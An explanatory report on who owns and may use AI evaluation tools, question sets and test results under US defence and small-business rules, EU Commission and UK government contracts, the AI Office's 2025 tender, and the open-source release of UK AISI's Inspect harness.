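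Where costs can be separated, the department judges funding at the "lowest practicable segregable portion" of the software, and gives the example of a subroutine that performs a specific function. One harness can therefore contain parts with different rights. The code that sends prompts to a model might be privately funded, while a scoring module written entirely on the contract carries unlimited rights. To benefit from this rule, an evaluator needs to keep the modules in separate files and have its programmers record their hours by module.

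### Government purposes and the five-year period

A "government purpose" is any activity to which the US government is a party. It includes competitive purchasing, cooperative agreements with international defence organisations, and sales or transfers to foreign governments, but not commercial use. The department could give a harness built with mixed funding to a rival evaluator for work on the next defence contract, but the rival could not use it to test models for an AI company. In 1995 commenters asked the department to limit the definition to US government contracts. It refused, partly because it has obligations to allies and partly because foreign governments sometimes pay for development under cooperative agreements.

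Before receiving the harness, outsiders must sign a standard nondisclosure agreement or hold a government contract with an equivalent clause. The standard agreement lets the evaluator sue the recipient directly for a breach.

The five years start when the parties sign the contract or modification that required the development, or when the agency exercises the option that required it. If a contract signed on 1 March 2026 calls for a harness that takes 18 months to build, the period ends on 1 March 2031, three and a half years after delivery. An option exercised in 2028 for a further module starts a separate five-year period for that module. When a period ends, the government gets unlimited rights and can let anyone use the software commercially. The evaluator can still sell the software but may have to compete with free copies.

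Commenters in 1995 objected that the five-year period was too short and should run from the end of the work. One proposed tying its length to each side's share of the cost. The department pointed out that the expiry date has to appear on the software at delivery, so later accounting corrections could leave copies of the same program with different dates.

Either side may ask to negotiate a different period. The codified section on software, *Government rights*, advised contracting officers to agree to a longer period if five years would not give the contractor time to bring the software to market, or if a subcontractor's interests required it. It also let the parties change the period at any time before delivery without either side giving something in return. The deviation drops both passages, although the clause still allows changes by mutual agreement. An evaluator that wants eight years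 should therefore ask before it signs, because the contracting officer may later want a price reduction in exchange.

Five years may be longer than a question set stays useful, since a difficult test can become too easy for models in a year or two. A harness stays useful longer because the evaluator can keep loading new tests into it, so an evaluator with limited bargaining power should probably focus on negotiating rights to the harness.

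The parties can negotiate other terms too, but the government may not accept less than limited rights in data or restricted rights in software. In *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, the law firm Burr & Forman predicts that the department will push for broader rights, either unlimited or government-purpose, and advises contractors to tie each deliverable, and the rights in it, to a specific line item in the contract.

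Under the department's own guidance, officials should consider alternatives to taking delivery of privately developed source code, so evaluators can propose them as counter-offers. One alternative is access to the code on the contractor's systems. Another is escrow, in which a third party holds the code and releases it to the government if an agreed event occurs. An agency worried that a small evaluator might go out of business could accept escrow instead of demanding the code at the start.

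### Questions, databases and test results

The civilian rules treat software as one kind of data, but the defence rules separate software from technical data, which they define as recorded information, in any form, "of a scientific or technical nature". Like the civilian clause, the defence rules exclude computer databases from software, so a file of questions that a harness loads is not software.

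The clause has no separate set of rights for databases, so the government's rights in one depend on what it contains. Virology questions and a written rubric for human markers are technical data, while a script that marks the answers is software.

Some test suites may fall outside the clause. Test questions about whether a model flatters its users or favours a political party are arguably neither scientific nor technical, and they are certainly not software. The clause would then give the government no rights in them, so the contract would need separate terms to cover them.

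Under the funding test, the government's rights in most technical data in defence contracts depend on who paid to develop the item, component or process that the data describe, such as an engine part. Evaluation questions do not describe anything of this kind, so the government's rights in them depend on who paid to create the questions.

The department's policy text states generally that the source of funds determines the licence, but the clause is narrower. It grants limited rights only in data related to privately developed items, components or processes, or in data created privately "in the performance of a contract" that does not require the development of such items, components or processes. A question bank that an evaluator wrote before the contract fits neither description well. The evaluator and the agency can avoid this problem by negotiating a licence that names the bank and including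 it in the contract.

Regardless of the funding test, the government gets unlimited rights in "studies, analyses, test data, or similar data" produced for the contract if the contract specified the study, test or similar work. If a contract requires an evaluator to test five models and deliver the transcripts and scores, the government has unlimited rights in those results even if the evaluator paid half the cost. It also has unlimited rights in the measurements from a human uplift study the contract required. If the evaluator tests a sixth model on its own initiative and at its own expense, the rule probably doesn't cover those results.

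It is less clear whether the questions themselves are "test data". The term ordinarily means data that a test produces, which would exclude the questions. But an agency could argue that questions written to its specification are "similar data". That reading would remove most of the protection for test suites with mixed funding, so an evaluator that has put its own money into the questions should have the contract state which rights apply.

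Software manuals also fall outside the funding test. The government gets unlimited rights in any user manual or installation guide that the contract requires the evaluator to deliver, even if the software was developed entirely with private money. Evaluators should therefore keep real test questions and answers out of the worked examples in their manuals.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator signs a fixed-price contract with a defence agency on 1 March 2026. It has already built a working harness with $400,000 of its own money and has never released it. The contract calls for an extension that runs tests on a simulated military network. The extension costs $400,000, of which the evaluator charges $250,000 to the contract and pays $150,000 from its internal research budget. The contract also calls for a set of cybersecurity questions, priced at $500,000, which cost the evaluator $650,000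 to write.

| Part | Private money that counts | Government money | Government's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base harness | $400,000 | None | Restricted |
| Extension | $150,000 | $250,000 | Government-purpose until 1 March 2031, then unlimited |
| Question set | None | $500,000 | Unlimited |

The base harness is a separate program that worked before the contract began, so the government gets only restricted rights in it. The extension has mixed funding. The evaluator paid 37.5% of the extension's cost, but the government's rights would be the same at 5% or 95%.

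The evaluator also spent $150,000 of its own on the questions, but it gains no rights by doing so. Under the deviation, if a contractor's total costs exceed the price of a fixed-price contract, the extra cost of completing the development does not count when deciding who funded it. A contractor that agrees to a fixed price keeps any savings and bears any loss. Without this rule, a company could bid low, overspend and claim a share of the rights because of its loss. That reasoning applies equally to the questions, so the evaluator would have only a weak argument that the rule excludes them because it refers to "development" costs and questions are "created".

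The evaluator must also make sure its $150,000 for the extension does not look like an overrun. If it agreed to build the extension for $250,000 and then spent $400,000, the agency could disregard the difference and claim unlimited rights. The evaluator has a much stronger position if it planned the contribution in advance, charged it to a research account under its normal accounting practice and recorded the arrangement in the contract. It could also spend the $150,000 before the contract on a module that works by itself, which would then be wholly privately funded.

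#### If the harness cannot be separated

Now suppose the programmers built the extension by rewriting code throughout the base harness, and nobody can tell which functions the original $400,000 paid for. The funding test then applies to the harness as a whole. It cost $800,000, of which the evaluator paid $550,000, or about 69%. The government gets government-purpose rights in the whole harness and unlimited rights from March 2031.

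The evaluator has lost its restricted-rights protection for the base, even though the government paid nothing more. It still has the original version from before the contract, but that version will be worth less once the government can release a better one. It could have avoided this by writing the extension as a plug-in that calls the base harness through a defined interface.

#### If the base is commercial software

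In another variation, the evaluator published the base harness under an open-source licence before the contract, and universities and AI companies use it. The deviation defines commercial software as software that is developed or regularly used for non-governmental purposes and that the owner has sold, leased or licensed to the public, or has offered to sell, lease or license to the public. A free licence to the public fits that wording, so no DFARS clause governs the government's rights in the base harness. The government gets the harness under the same open licence as everyone else, and that licence will normally let the government copy, change and share it far more freely than restricted rights would.

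Whether the extension is also commercial depends on whether it is a "minor modification", meaning a change that does not significantly alter the software's non-governmental function, or one of a type that sellers customarily provide in the commercial market. Cost is not part of the definition. Commercial customers probably do not normally get support for a simulated military network, so the extension would remain non-commercial software with mixed funding and carry government-purpose rights.

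If the modification counted as minor, the evaluator could argue that the whole modified harness is commercial and that the open licence governs all of it. The agency could cite the department's 1995 position that the development contract determines the government's rights in software that government money pays for. In the same document, the department suggested that a contractor combining commercial and government-funded code use one of the authorised markings or agree on a special one with the contracting officer.

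The questions are unaffected in both variations, and the government has unlimited rights in them.

### Listing and marking restrictions

An evaluator must claim its restrictions before it wins the contract. Under provision 252.227-7992, each bid includes a signed list of the data and software that the bidder intends to deliver with less than unlimited rights. For each item, the bidder gives the basis for the restriction, the category of rights and the name of the party asserting the restriction. The evaluator in the example would list the base harness as restricted and the extension as government-purpose, and would leave out the question set. A bidder with nothing to restrict writes "none".

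The list must also cover subcontractors' material, so an evaluator that licenses questions from a university has to ask the university about its claims before bidding. If a bidder omits the list, the contracting officer gives the bidder a chance to add it, but the bid is ineligible if the bidder does not.

After award, the evaluator can add items to the list only if it has new information, or if it left them out by accident and the omission would not have materially affected the choice of winner. The list becomes an attachment to the contract, and the evaluator may not deliver anything with a restrictive marking unless it is listed there.

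The government may consider the bidder's list of restrictions when it compares bids. It may not reject a bidder for offering privately developed software with restrictions, or require the bidder to grant more than the standard rights as a condition of award. The two rules are hard to reconcile in practice, because an agency that wants to share a harness with other evaluators can score a restricted one lower, and the bidder may then feel pressure to offer more rights.

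The evaluator must also mark the material on delivery. The clause prescribes the exact wording of each marking, called a legend. The legend for government-purpose rights gives the contract number, the contractor's name and address, and the date the restriction expires. It goes on the transmittal document or storage container and on each printed page that contains restricted material. Electronic transfers must include a notice of the restrictions.

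A company's usual "confidential and proprietary" stamp does not conform to the clause. If the evaluator fails to correct it within 60 days of the contracting officer's notice, the government may ignore it or remove it at the evaluator's expense. The prescribed legend for restricted rights mistakenly cites 252.227-7014, the old software clause, which the deviation has withdrawn. Correcting the number might technically make the legend non-conforming, so it is safer to use the wording as printed and ask the contracting officer to confirm in writing that it is acceptable.

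If a legend is missing, the government presumes that it has unlimited rights, and the evaluator has six months to ask for permission to correct an accidental omission, much as under the civilian clause. While a request is pending, the contracting officer should hold back the material as far as practicable.

Neither the list nor the legend determines what rights the government has. A contracting officer may challenge a restriction if there are reasonable grounds to doubt it, but not merely because the government wants broader rights. The challenge must be made within six years after final payment or delivery, whichever is later, unless the claim was fraudulent or the material is publicly available without restrictions.

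As under the civilian clause, the evaluator has 60 days to respond, and the government must normally respect the restriction until any appeal ends. The agency head can override this in urgent or compelling circumstances. The clause requires contractors to keep records that justify their markings. In the example, those records would include a dated copy of the base harness, the programmers' time sheets and the accounts for the internal research budget.

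Copyright is simpler under the defence clause than under the civilian one because the evaluator does not need permission to assert it. The evaluator also keeps every right that it does not license to the government. The evaluator in the example could therefore enforce its copyright in the questions against a rival that copied them without authority, although the government can authorise the rival to copy them under its unlimited rights.

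### Small-business research awards

Small companies can get much stronger protection through two federal programmes, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR). Awards usually begin with a feasibility study in phase I and continue with development in phase II. Phase III is later work that derives from, extends or completes the earlier work but is funded from outside the two programmes. A rule published in December 2024 clarifies which phase III work the protection covers (Department of Defense, 2024).

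Under these awards, the government pays for the work but gets only limited rights in the technical data and restricted rights in the software for 20 years from the date of the award. After that, it gets government-purpose rights, which never turn into unlimited rights. If the evaluator in the example had written its questions under an SBIR award made on 1 March 2026, the government would have had only limited rights in them until March 2046, regardless of the cost overrun. That protection would almost certainly outlast the questions' usefulness for testing new models.

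The SBIR clause lists exceptions that give the government unlimited rights, including manuals and anything already public, but it omits the general clause's category of studies, analyses and test data. A small evaluator's transcripts and scores can therefore have the same 20 years of protection as its questions. Under an ordinary defence contract that specified the tests, the government would have unlimited rights in the transcripts and scores.

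The evaluator still has to list and mark the material. The SBIR legend shows when the protection expires, and unmarked deliveries are likewise presumed to carry unlimited rights. An agency that needs broader rights may negotiate for them only after award, and it may not make the award depend on the company's agreement.

Later contracts do not extend the 20 years, but new material gets its own 20-year period. If the evaluator adds 100 questions under a phase III contract awarded in 2030, the original questions stay protected until 2046 and the new ones until 2050. Older awards may follow different rules. In the Department of War's example of a 2016 contract, protection lasted until five years after the project ended, and follow-on contracts could extend it. That older period still applies to the same data if the company delivers them again today.

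SBIR protection can also cover work done under another company's contract. If a large defence contractor hires a small evaluator to extend a test suite that began as an SBIR project, the evaluator's part can be phase III work even if the large contractor never held an SBIR award. The main contract should then include the SBIR clause, and the parties can add it by modification if they left it out.

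## Who owns evaluation tools under EU and British contracts

In American contracts, the evaluator normally keeps the copyright and the government gets a licence. Under the European Commission's standard service contract, the EU owns what the contractor creates for it. British departments can choose either arrangement, but their standard contract for small purchases makes the buyer the owner. An evaluator that writes 200 biology questions for CAISI can therefore usually keep selling them, but would need permission if it had written them for the Commission.

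### New work under the Commission's standard contract

The Commission's contracts combine general conditions, which change little between purchases, with special conditions that officials adapt each time. The December 2024 version appears in the European Commission's *ICES* (2025), a contract for scientific advice from a marine research organisation. Other EU bodies use almost identical clauses, as in the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Framework Service Contract* (2024), a draft contract for producing annual reports.

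Under these terms, the EU gets worldwide, irrevocable ownership of the "results" and of all intellectual property rights in new material that the contractor produces specifically for the EU. A result is any intended outcome of the contract, whatever its form. If a contract calls for a test suite, a harness and a report, the EU owns the new material in all three. It also owns the transcripts if the contractor has to deliver them.

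The EU owns the work as soon as the contractor creates it, even if the EU has not yet accepted or paid for it. A contractor in an invoice dispute therefore cannot use the copyright as leverage, although it may still hold the only copy of the files.

The clause is less clear about discarded drafts. One sentence covers new material that the contractor incorporates in the results, while the next covers all information that the contractor creates in performing the contract. Questions that the evaluator wrote but rejected fit only the second description. An evaluator that hopes to use them elsewhere would benefit from settling whether the clause covers them before signing.

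The general conditions do not license the results back to the contractor. One clause requires a contractor "making use of the results" to declare that they come from an EU contract. The drafters evidently expected contractors to make some use of the results, but the clause does not clearly permit it. An evaluator that wants to sell the new questions, or reuse a scoring script for another customer, should get written permission. Its biologists can still write fresh questions on the same subjects, provided they do not use the Commission's confidential information.

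The contractor also has to obtain the necessary rights from everyone who worked on the results. EU law generally gives employers the economic rights in software their employees write, but in some EU countries employees own the copyright in their other written work unless their contracts transfer it. An evaluator may therefore need contract terms that transfer the copyright in its test questions, even if it doesn't need them for its harness. The Commission can ask for the relevant part of an employment contract as proof.

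The European Data Protection Supervisor caps most of the contractor's liability at three times the value of the order concerned, or €600,000 on a €200,000 order. The cap does not apply if someone sues the buyer for infringing their intellectual property, as a freelance virologist could if they never signed over the rights in a question they wrote.

### Pre-existing material

The contractor normally keeps ownership of pre-existing material, which means anything that existed before the contractor used it to produce a result. Material the contractor creates after signing the contract can therefore qualify. Suppose an evaluator signs a three-year contract with the Commission in January 2026, writes 100 questions for a commercial product in 2027 and adds them to the Commission's test suite in 2028. The evaluator has a good argument that the questions are pre-existing. That argument is weaker if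 the evaluator wrote them with the Commission in mind, so it would need records to show who they were for.

The EU gets a non-exclusive, irrevocable licence to pre-existing material at no extra charge, for as long as the material is legally protected. The licence starts only when the Commission has received and approved the results, so the EU could own a new module for months before it has a licence to the older harness that the module needs to run.

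The Commission cannot pass the licence to others, with two exceptions. It may sub-license the pre-existing material to people and organisations that work for it or cooperate with it, but only for their work for the EU. It may also publish a report that contains the material and let readers reuse the report as a whole, but not the pre-existing parts separately. Evaluators should therefore keep live test questions out of their reports, even as examples.

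#### How special conditions can change the default

Under the special conditions of the marine contract, the contractor first licenses its pre-existing rights to the EU in the usual way. The next paragraph, "by derogation", gives the EU full and irrevocable ownership of those rights. The two terms conflict, but a court would probably follow the second because it expressly departs from the general rule. An evaluator that signed the same wording could lose ownership of the harness or question bank on which its business depends. The European Data Protection Supervisor asks only for a licence to pre-existing rights.

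Special conditions take precedence over general ones, and the contractor's bid ranks last, so a bidder cannot protect its question bank just by reserving its rights in the bid. By bidding, it also gives up its own standard terms, including end-user agreements, unless the special conditions expressly mention them. In US commercial purchases, by contrast, a software seller's customary licence is the normal starting point.

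Bidders should raise these problems before the deadline. After signature, the parties may not amend the contract in a way that alters the original conditions of the competition, and a major concession on ownership could do that.

#### Listing and proof

The contractor must list all pre-existing rights in the results and identify their owners, or declare that there are none. The list is due with the final invoice at the latest. In the marine contract, the European Commission also required a list with the interim invoice, 24 months after signature.

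US defence contracts require a similar list before award, and a bidder that fails to provide one can lose the contract. The EU clause on listing sets no such penalty and does not transfer unlisted material to the EU. Still, an evaluator that omits the list may be paid later and may struggle years afterwards to prove that a question was its own.

The Commission can ask for evidence even after the contract ends. For software, this includes each product's name and version number and a copy of its licence. A harness may depend on dozens of open-source components, so these details are much easier to record during development.

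The Commission may accept restrictions on some pre-existing material if the contractor tells it beforehand. The material must be easy to identify and separate from the rest, it must not be a substantial part of the results, and satisfactory replacements must exist at no extra cost. A charting library in a reporting tool could meet these requirements, but the owner of a private question bank at the centre of a test would need a special condition because the bank could not meet them.

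### What the buyer may do with the results

Each contract lists the permitted uses. The Commission may install and copy the results, share them with its contractors, and make them available to other EU institutions and to member states' institutions. It may also publish them, put them in open-data portals, and translate or shorten them. The EU owns new material, so it can also license that material to third parties.

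The European Data Protection Supervisor's list includes adding and changing functions, and giving source code to third parties to modify. The marine contract's list has neither. The difference probably matters little for new software, because the general conditions give the EU the right to adapt the program and to receive its source code. But the licence to pre-existing software covers only the uses set out in the contract, so the Commission's right to rewrite an evaluator's older harness could depend on the list.

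The Commission must consult the contractor on adaptations outside the list. The contractor has a month to reply and may not charge for agreeing. It can refuse only if a creator shows that the change may harm their honour or reputation. A programmer's dislike of the Commission's changes to a scoring module would not be enough alone.

The terms also leave some doubt about whether the Commission may publish private questions. The licence appears to let it publish a pre-existing question bank, because publication is a permitted use. However, the confidentiality clause bars each side from disclosing the other's confidential information to third parties without written agreement. The Commission may still share it with EU bodies, and with contractors that need it and accept equally strict duties. The evaluator could reasonably argue that this clause prevents publication, but a special condition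 removing publication from the permitted uses would be safer.

### The AI Office's 2025 tender

In 2025 the AI Office sought outside help to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The tender, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Bids were due by 25 August, and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025). A procurement adviser's forum post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the amount for each lot, a part of the tender with its own contract.

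| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes the work in the first five lots. The contractors are to develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission" and bring existing, publicly available evaluations into the same framework. They will also hold workshops on how harm might occur, write a standard risk assessment procedure, brief the AI Office on new developments and run red-teaming or uplift studies on request.

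The notice does not allocate ownership, which is a matter for the contract. *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* (2025), from a later European Commission tender for two chatbots, says that the draft contract will define and govern the parties' relationship. The chatbot specifications also require the contractor to list every source it feeds into the chatbots and record whether the source is free of copyright, owned by the EU or licensed to it. The AI Office could have added similar requirements for test suites, or changed the standard terms in its special conditions.

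Under the unmodified standard terms, the EU would own the new tools. That fits the phrase "private to the Commission", since the owner can decide whether to disclose the tools and can stop the evaluator from selling them. But the terms would restrict the evaluator much more than the Commission, which could publish the tools if it changed its mind.

The contractor may not own the existing public tests it includes. If anyone can download a test under an open licence, the Commission can too, and the contractor's new contribution is the code that connects the test to the Commission's system. The contractor must still warrant that it has obtained all the rights needed for the uses in the contract. That warranty could be false if, for example, the test's licence forbids modification. The contractor should check each licence before it promises to include the test.

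### The consortium for CBRN risks

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the consortium that won the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI as members and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors, but SecureBio (2026) describes all six as members.

Whether an organisation is a joint bidder or a subcontractor affects who pays if something goes wrong. In the chatbot tender, all members of a joint bid are liable for the whole contract, whereas subcontractors have no direct contract with the Commission. If the same rules apply here, the Commission could pursue FAR.AI or SaferAI over a copyright defect in SecureBio's questions. The members would benefit from agreeing among themselves who bears that loss.

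Over three years, SecureBio plans to integrate established tests into the Commission's framework, including its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology. It also plans to write custom evaluations for biological threats that current tests do not cover well. The rest of its work consists of quality checks, comparisons with human experts and software to run the evaluations.

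The existing test would be pre-existing material, so SecureBio and any co-owners would keep their rights and the EU would get a licence. The notice called for evaluations that are "publicly available", but even a well-known test may have private questions. If SecureBio supplies private questions, it has good reason to ask for a special condition against publishing them.

The custom tests would belong to the EU as soon as they were created. SecureBio also has an award from CAISI, and it would need the Commission's permission to deliver the same questions to CAISI. Questions it had already written for CAISI would count as pre-existing under the EU contract. SecureBio could license them to the Commission if it still owned them, but the Commission could not make them private if the US government already had the right to share them.

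When a study compares AI models with human experts, its parts could have different owners. If SecureBio has virologists take its existing test as part of the EU contract, SecureBio keeps ownership of the questions, but the EU owns any rights in the new measurements. SecureBio would probably need permission to publish the experts' scores.

The standard terms would divide a typical delivery as follows.

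| Material | Owner | The Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test | Evaluator or other original owner | Licence for the uses in the contract; limited sub-licensing |
| Custom test | EU | Full control, including licensing to others |
| Old questions with new wording | EU for the new wording; original owner for the rest | Can use the whole, but cannot freely license the old wording |
| Existing harness | Evaluator or other original owner | Licence for the uses in the contract |
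| New software module | EU | Full control, with source code |
| New transcripts and measurements | EU, so far as any rights exist | Use and publication, subject to confidentiality |

FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the fourth lot, which covers harmful manipulation. The EU would own the prompts that FAR.AI writes for the CBRN contract, so FAR.AI should ask before using them in the harmful manipulation contract, even though both are for the AI Office.

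For the fifth lot, the AI Office chose the consultancy Technopolis Group, which is working with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The work includes tailored evaluations and a technical compliance toolkit. Universities differ on who owns their researchers' work, so Technopolis needs clear transfers of rights from the academics or their employers.

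The terms on pre-existing material could matter most in the sixth lot, where the notice calls for software, cloud infrastructure support and a method for testing agents. A supplier would probably adapt its own existing harness or an open-source one such as UK AISI's Inspect. The EU would then own the additions but not the original harness, and could not demand exclusive rights in code that the public already uses.

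### Ownership in British contracts

A British department that wants to own a commissioned test suite needs a written assignment signed by the current owner or on the owner's behalf. If the contract does not address rights in the suite, the courts may imply a licence from the circumstances, but they usually imply no more than the buyer needs.

The radio station Classic FM hired a music expert, Robin Ray, to help build its catalogue of recordings. The contract did not deal with copyright, and the station later wanted to license copies of its database to foreign broadcasters. In *Robin Ray v Classic FM* (1998), the High Court held that Ray owned the copyright in his contributions and that the station's implied licence covered only its own broadcasting in the United Kingdom. A department that relied on an implied licence could likewise run a test suite itself but might not be able to give it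 to CAISI.

The government's model contracts avoid this problem by dividing rights into "existing" and "new". Existing rights cover work that a party developed independently of the contract, whether before or after it began. New rights cover work that the supplier creates for the contract.

Under the Short Form Contract, which is for simple, low-value purchases, the buyer owns the new rights by default. The supplier may use them during the contract to do the work but gets no general right to sell the results. The supplier keeps its existing rights and gives the buyer a perpetual, irrevocable and transferable licence to use, change and sub-license them so far as the buyer needs them to use what it bought. This licence is broader than the Commission's standard one, which is normally non-transferable.

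Model contracts for larger purchases offer the department a choice:

- The buyer owns the new rights, and the supplier may use them only to perform the contract.
- The buyer owns them, and the supplier also gets a non-exclusive licence to exploit them.
- The supplier owns them, and the buyer gets a licence that extends to wider public-sector work.
- The supplier owns them, and the buyer's licence covers only the current contract.

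The department records its choice in the contract, and that choice matters more than any default. For a secret test of pathogen knowledge, the first option gives the department the most control. The third may suit a harness better, because the supplier can maintain it for other customers while departments keep using it. The fourth is usually cheaper for the supplier to offer but could prevent another department from using the test. Under G-Cloud, the government's framework for buying cloud services, the supplier generally keeps its product and the department pays to use it. This arrangement would suit a hosted harness.

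In October 2025 UK AISI's parent department also awarded SaferAI, a member of the EU's CBRN consortium, £63,542.92 to review how the institute assesses risk. According to the award notice, DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2025), the department did not hold a competition because, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. The notice does not set out the ownership terms.

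If the department used the Short Form Contract without changes, it owns the text of the review, and SaferAI keeps the methods and materials it had developed independently. SaferAI could then apply the same general approach to its work for the Commission, but it could not copy passages from the British review without permission. In any case, it could not use confidential details about UK AISI's procedures.

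Grants usually leave ownership with the recipient. Under the government's model grant agreement, the recipient owns the material it produces, and the funding department gets a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to use it for the funded activities and other projects. A university that built a test suite under a UK AISI grant on these terms could keep developing and licensing it. Research councils and other funding partners have their own conditions, so a jointly funded project may follow different rules.

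When an agency offers a bounty for submissions that meet published criteria, ownership depends on the competition's rules and any document the entrant signs. Someone submitting a cybersecurity task should check whether the rules require them to assign their rights or only to license them, and whether the agency may keep using submissions that do not win.

The table compares the usual starting positions in the EU, the UK and the two US regimes. The parties can change many of these terms.

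| Contract | Owner of new work | Buyer's rights in new work | Pre-existing material |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Commission standard terms | EU, from creation | Full ownership | Evaluator keeps it; EU gets an irrevocable licence with limited sub-licensing |
| UK: Short Form Contract | Buyer | Full ownership | Evaluator keeps it; buyer gets a transferable licence to use what it bought |
| UK: supplier-owned option | Evaluator | Licence for the contract alone or for wider public-sector work | Evaluator keeps it; buyer gets a licence |
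| US civilian: FAR 52.227-14 | Evaluator | Unlimited rights, or a narrower licence if the agency permits a copyright claim | Evaluator keeps it; unlimited rights unless it qualifies for protection and the evaluator withholds or marks it |
| US defence: DFARS deviation | Evaluator | Unlimited or government-purpose rights, or limited or restricted rights, mainly according to who paid | Evaluator keeps it; limited or restricted rights if it qualifies and the evaluator lists and marks it |

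## Releasing government-funded evaluation software as open source

A government that holds enough rights in a harness can publish the source code under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the program for any purpose, including a commercial one. UK AISI released its own harness, Inspect, this way in May 2024. Other governments, evaluators and AI companies now use it to run their tests.

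### How Inspect works

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation describes a test as a combination of a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. The dataset is a table of questions, each with a correct answer or instructions for grading. Solvers are code that puts each question to the model and obtains its answer. The scorer is code that marks the answer.

One example in the documentation tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. In one question, Noah leaves the patio, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The first solver tells the model to reason step by step, the second sends the question and collects the reply, and the third has the model criticise and improve its reply. The scorer then has a model compare the final answer with the correct one, "pantry", because models word the same answer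 in many ways. Inspect records every step of the test in a log.

Tests of hacking or programming need a more complex setup. A solver can give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let it work through many steps. The model's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code from damaging the tester's machines.

Each part of a test can have its own owner and licence. An evaluator can use confidential question files and solvers with Inspect without publishing them. For example, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) covers a talk in which JJ Allaire, the engineer who created Inspect, said that UK AISI has an internal package of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals, and that its testers plug them into Inspect as solvers.

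### The release and the licence

The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) announced the platform's release on 10 May, although early versions had been on the Python Package Index since April. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, personally approved the release. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, argued that organisations can only work together on safety testing if they share an approach that all of them can use. He also presented the release as a way of giving back to open-source AI projects, such as Pythia, that publish their training data and code.

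Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, put more weight on trust. Outsiders can read the code and check the institute's methods, which may reassure people who would doubt results from a secret system. He also expected openness to give the institute influence over others' standards. That influence helps the institute when it buys tests, since evaluators who already use Inspect can deliver new work in a format the institute can run.

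The institute chose the MIT licence. It's FOSS's *UK's AI Safety Regulation Tool is Now Open-Source* explains that this licence lets anyone copy, change, publish, sublicense or sell the software. The main condition is that every substantial copy must keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence also disclaims all warranties, so a user who gets a wrong score because of a bug will normally have no claim against the institute.

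The licence imposes no other conditions, so an AI company can change Inspect, keep the changes secret and sell the result. It does not have to pay, explain how it uses the software or publish the scores it gets. A "copyleft" licence such as the GNU General Public License would have required anyone distributing a modified version to offer the source code on the same terms. That might have brought more improvements back to the institute, but it could also have put off evaluators that sell software.

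The choice is hard to reverse. The institute can put future versions under different terms, but people who already have a copy can keep using and sharing it under the old ones.

### Who wrote Inspect and who maintains it

Programmers propose changes to a project like Inspect through pull requests, which a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects. By late August 2025, 155 accounts had opened 1,613 of them, according to Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a page of statistics on the repository. Two accounts in Allaire's name had opened 655, or 41%, and an account called dragonstyle had opened another 345. Several of the next busiest accounts have names that suggest a link to the institute or its parent department. Pull requests vary greatly in size, so the counts are only a rough guide to who wrote the code, but based on them, a small core team appears to have done most of the work, with many outsiders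 each doing a little.

The code's ownership is less clear. Crown copyright would cover the work of the institute's own engineers. Allaire's case study lists him as a staff engineer at the institute in 2024, but Husain writes that Allaire developed Inspect during a sabbatical there. If he was a Crown employee at the time, the Crown owns his contributions. If he was a contractor or on loan from another employer, the institute would have needed an assignment or a licence. The package and the repository's citation file both name the institute as author, but this does not prove ownership.

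Outside contributors normally keep the copyright in what they add, so Inspect probably has dozens of copyright owners. Under the terms of GitHub, which hosts the code, anyone who contributes to a licensed repository licenses their contribution on the same terms, unless they have agreed otherwise. The MIT licence allows almost any use, so having many owners causes few problems. But the institute would need every owner's agreement to sell exclusive rights in the whole program.

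The repository is still in a government account, and the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) was the project's tenth release in September 2026. Some of the work seems to have moved outside government, however. Allaire has since founded a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, and Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools. Anthropic handed its own open-source test tool, Petri, to Meridian so that it would be independent of any AI company and people would see its results as neutral. A similar argument could apply to a government's harness once other governments depend on it, and the MIT licence lets a nonprofit continue the work without negotiating for the rights.

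### Inspect Evals

Most of the ready-made tests for Inspect are in a separate collection, Inspect Evals. UK AISI launched it in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* explains that many organisations had been writing their own private versions of the same public benchmarks. This duplicated work and meant that nobody else reviewed the code. A tester can now use a single command to run a benchmark that once took a long time to set up.

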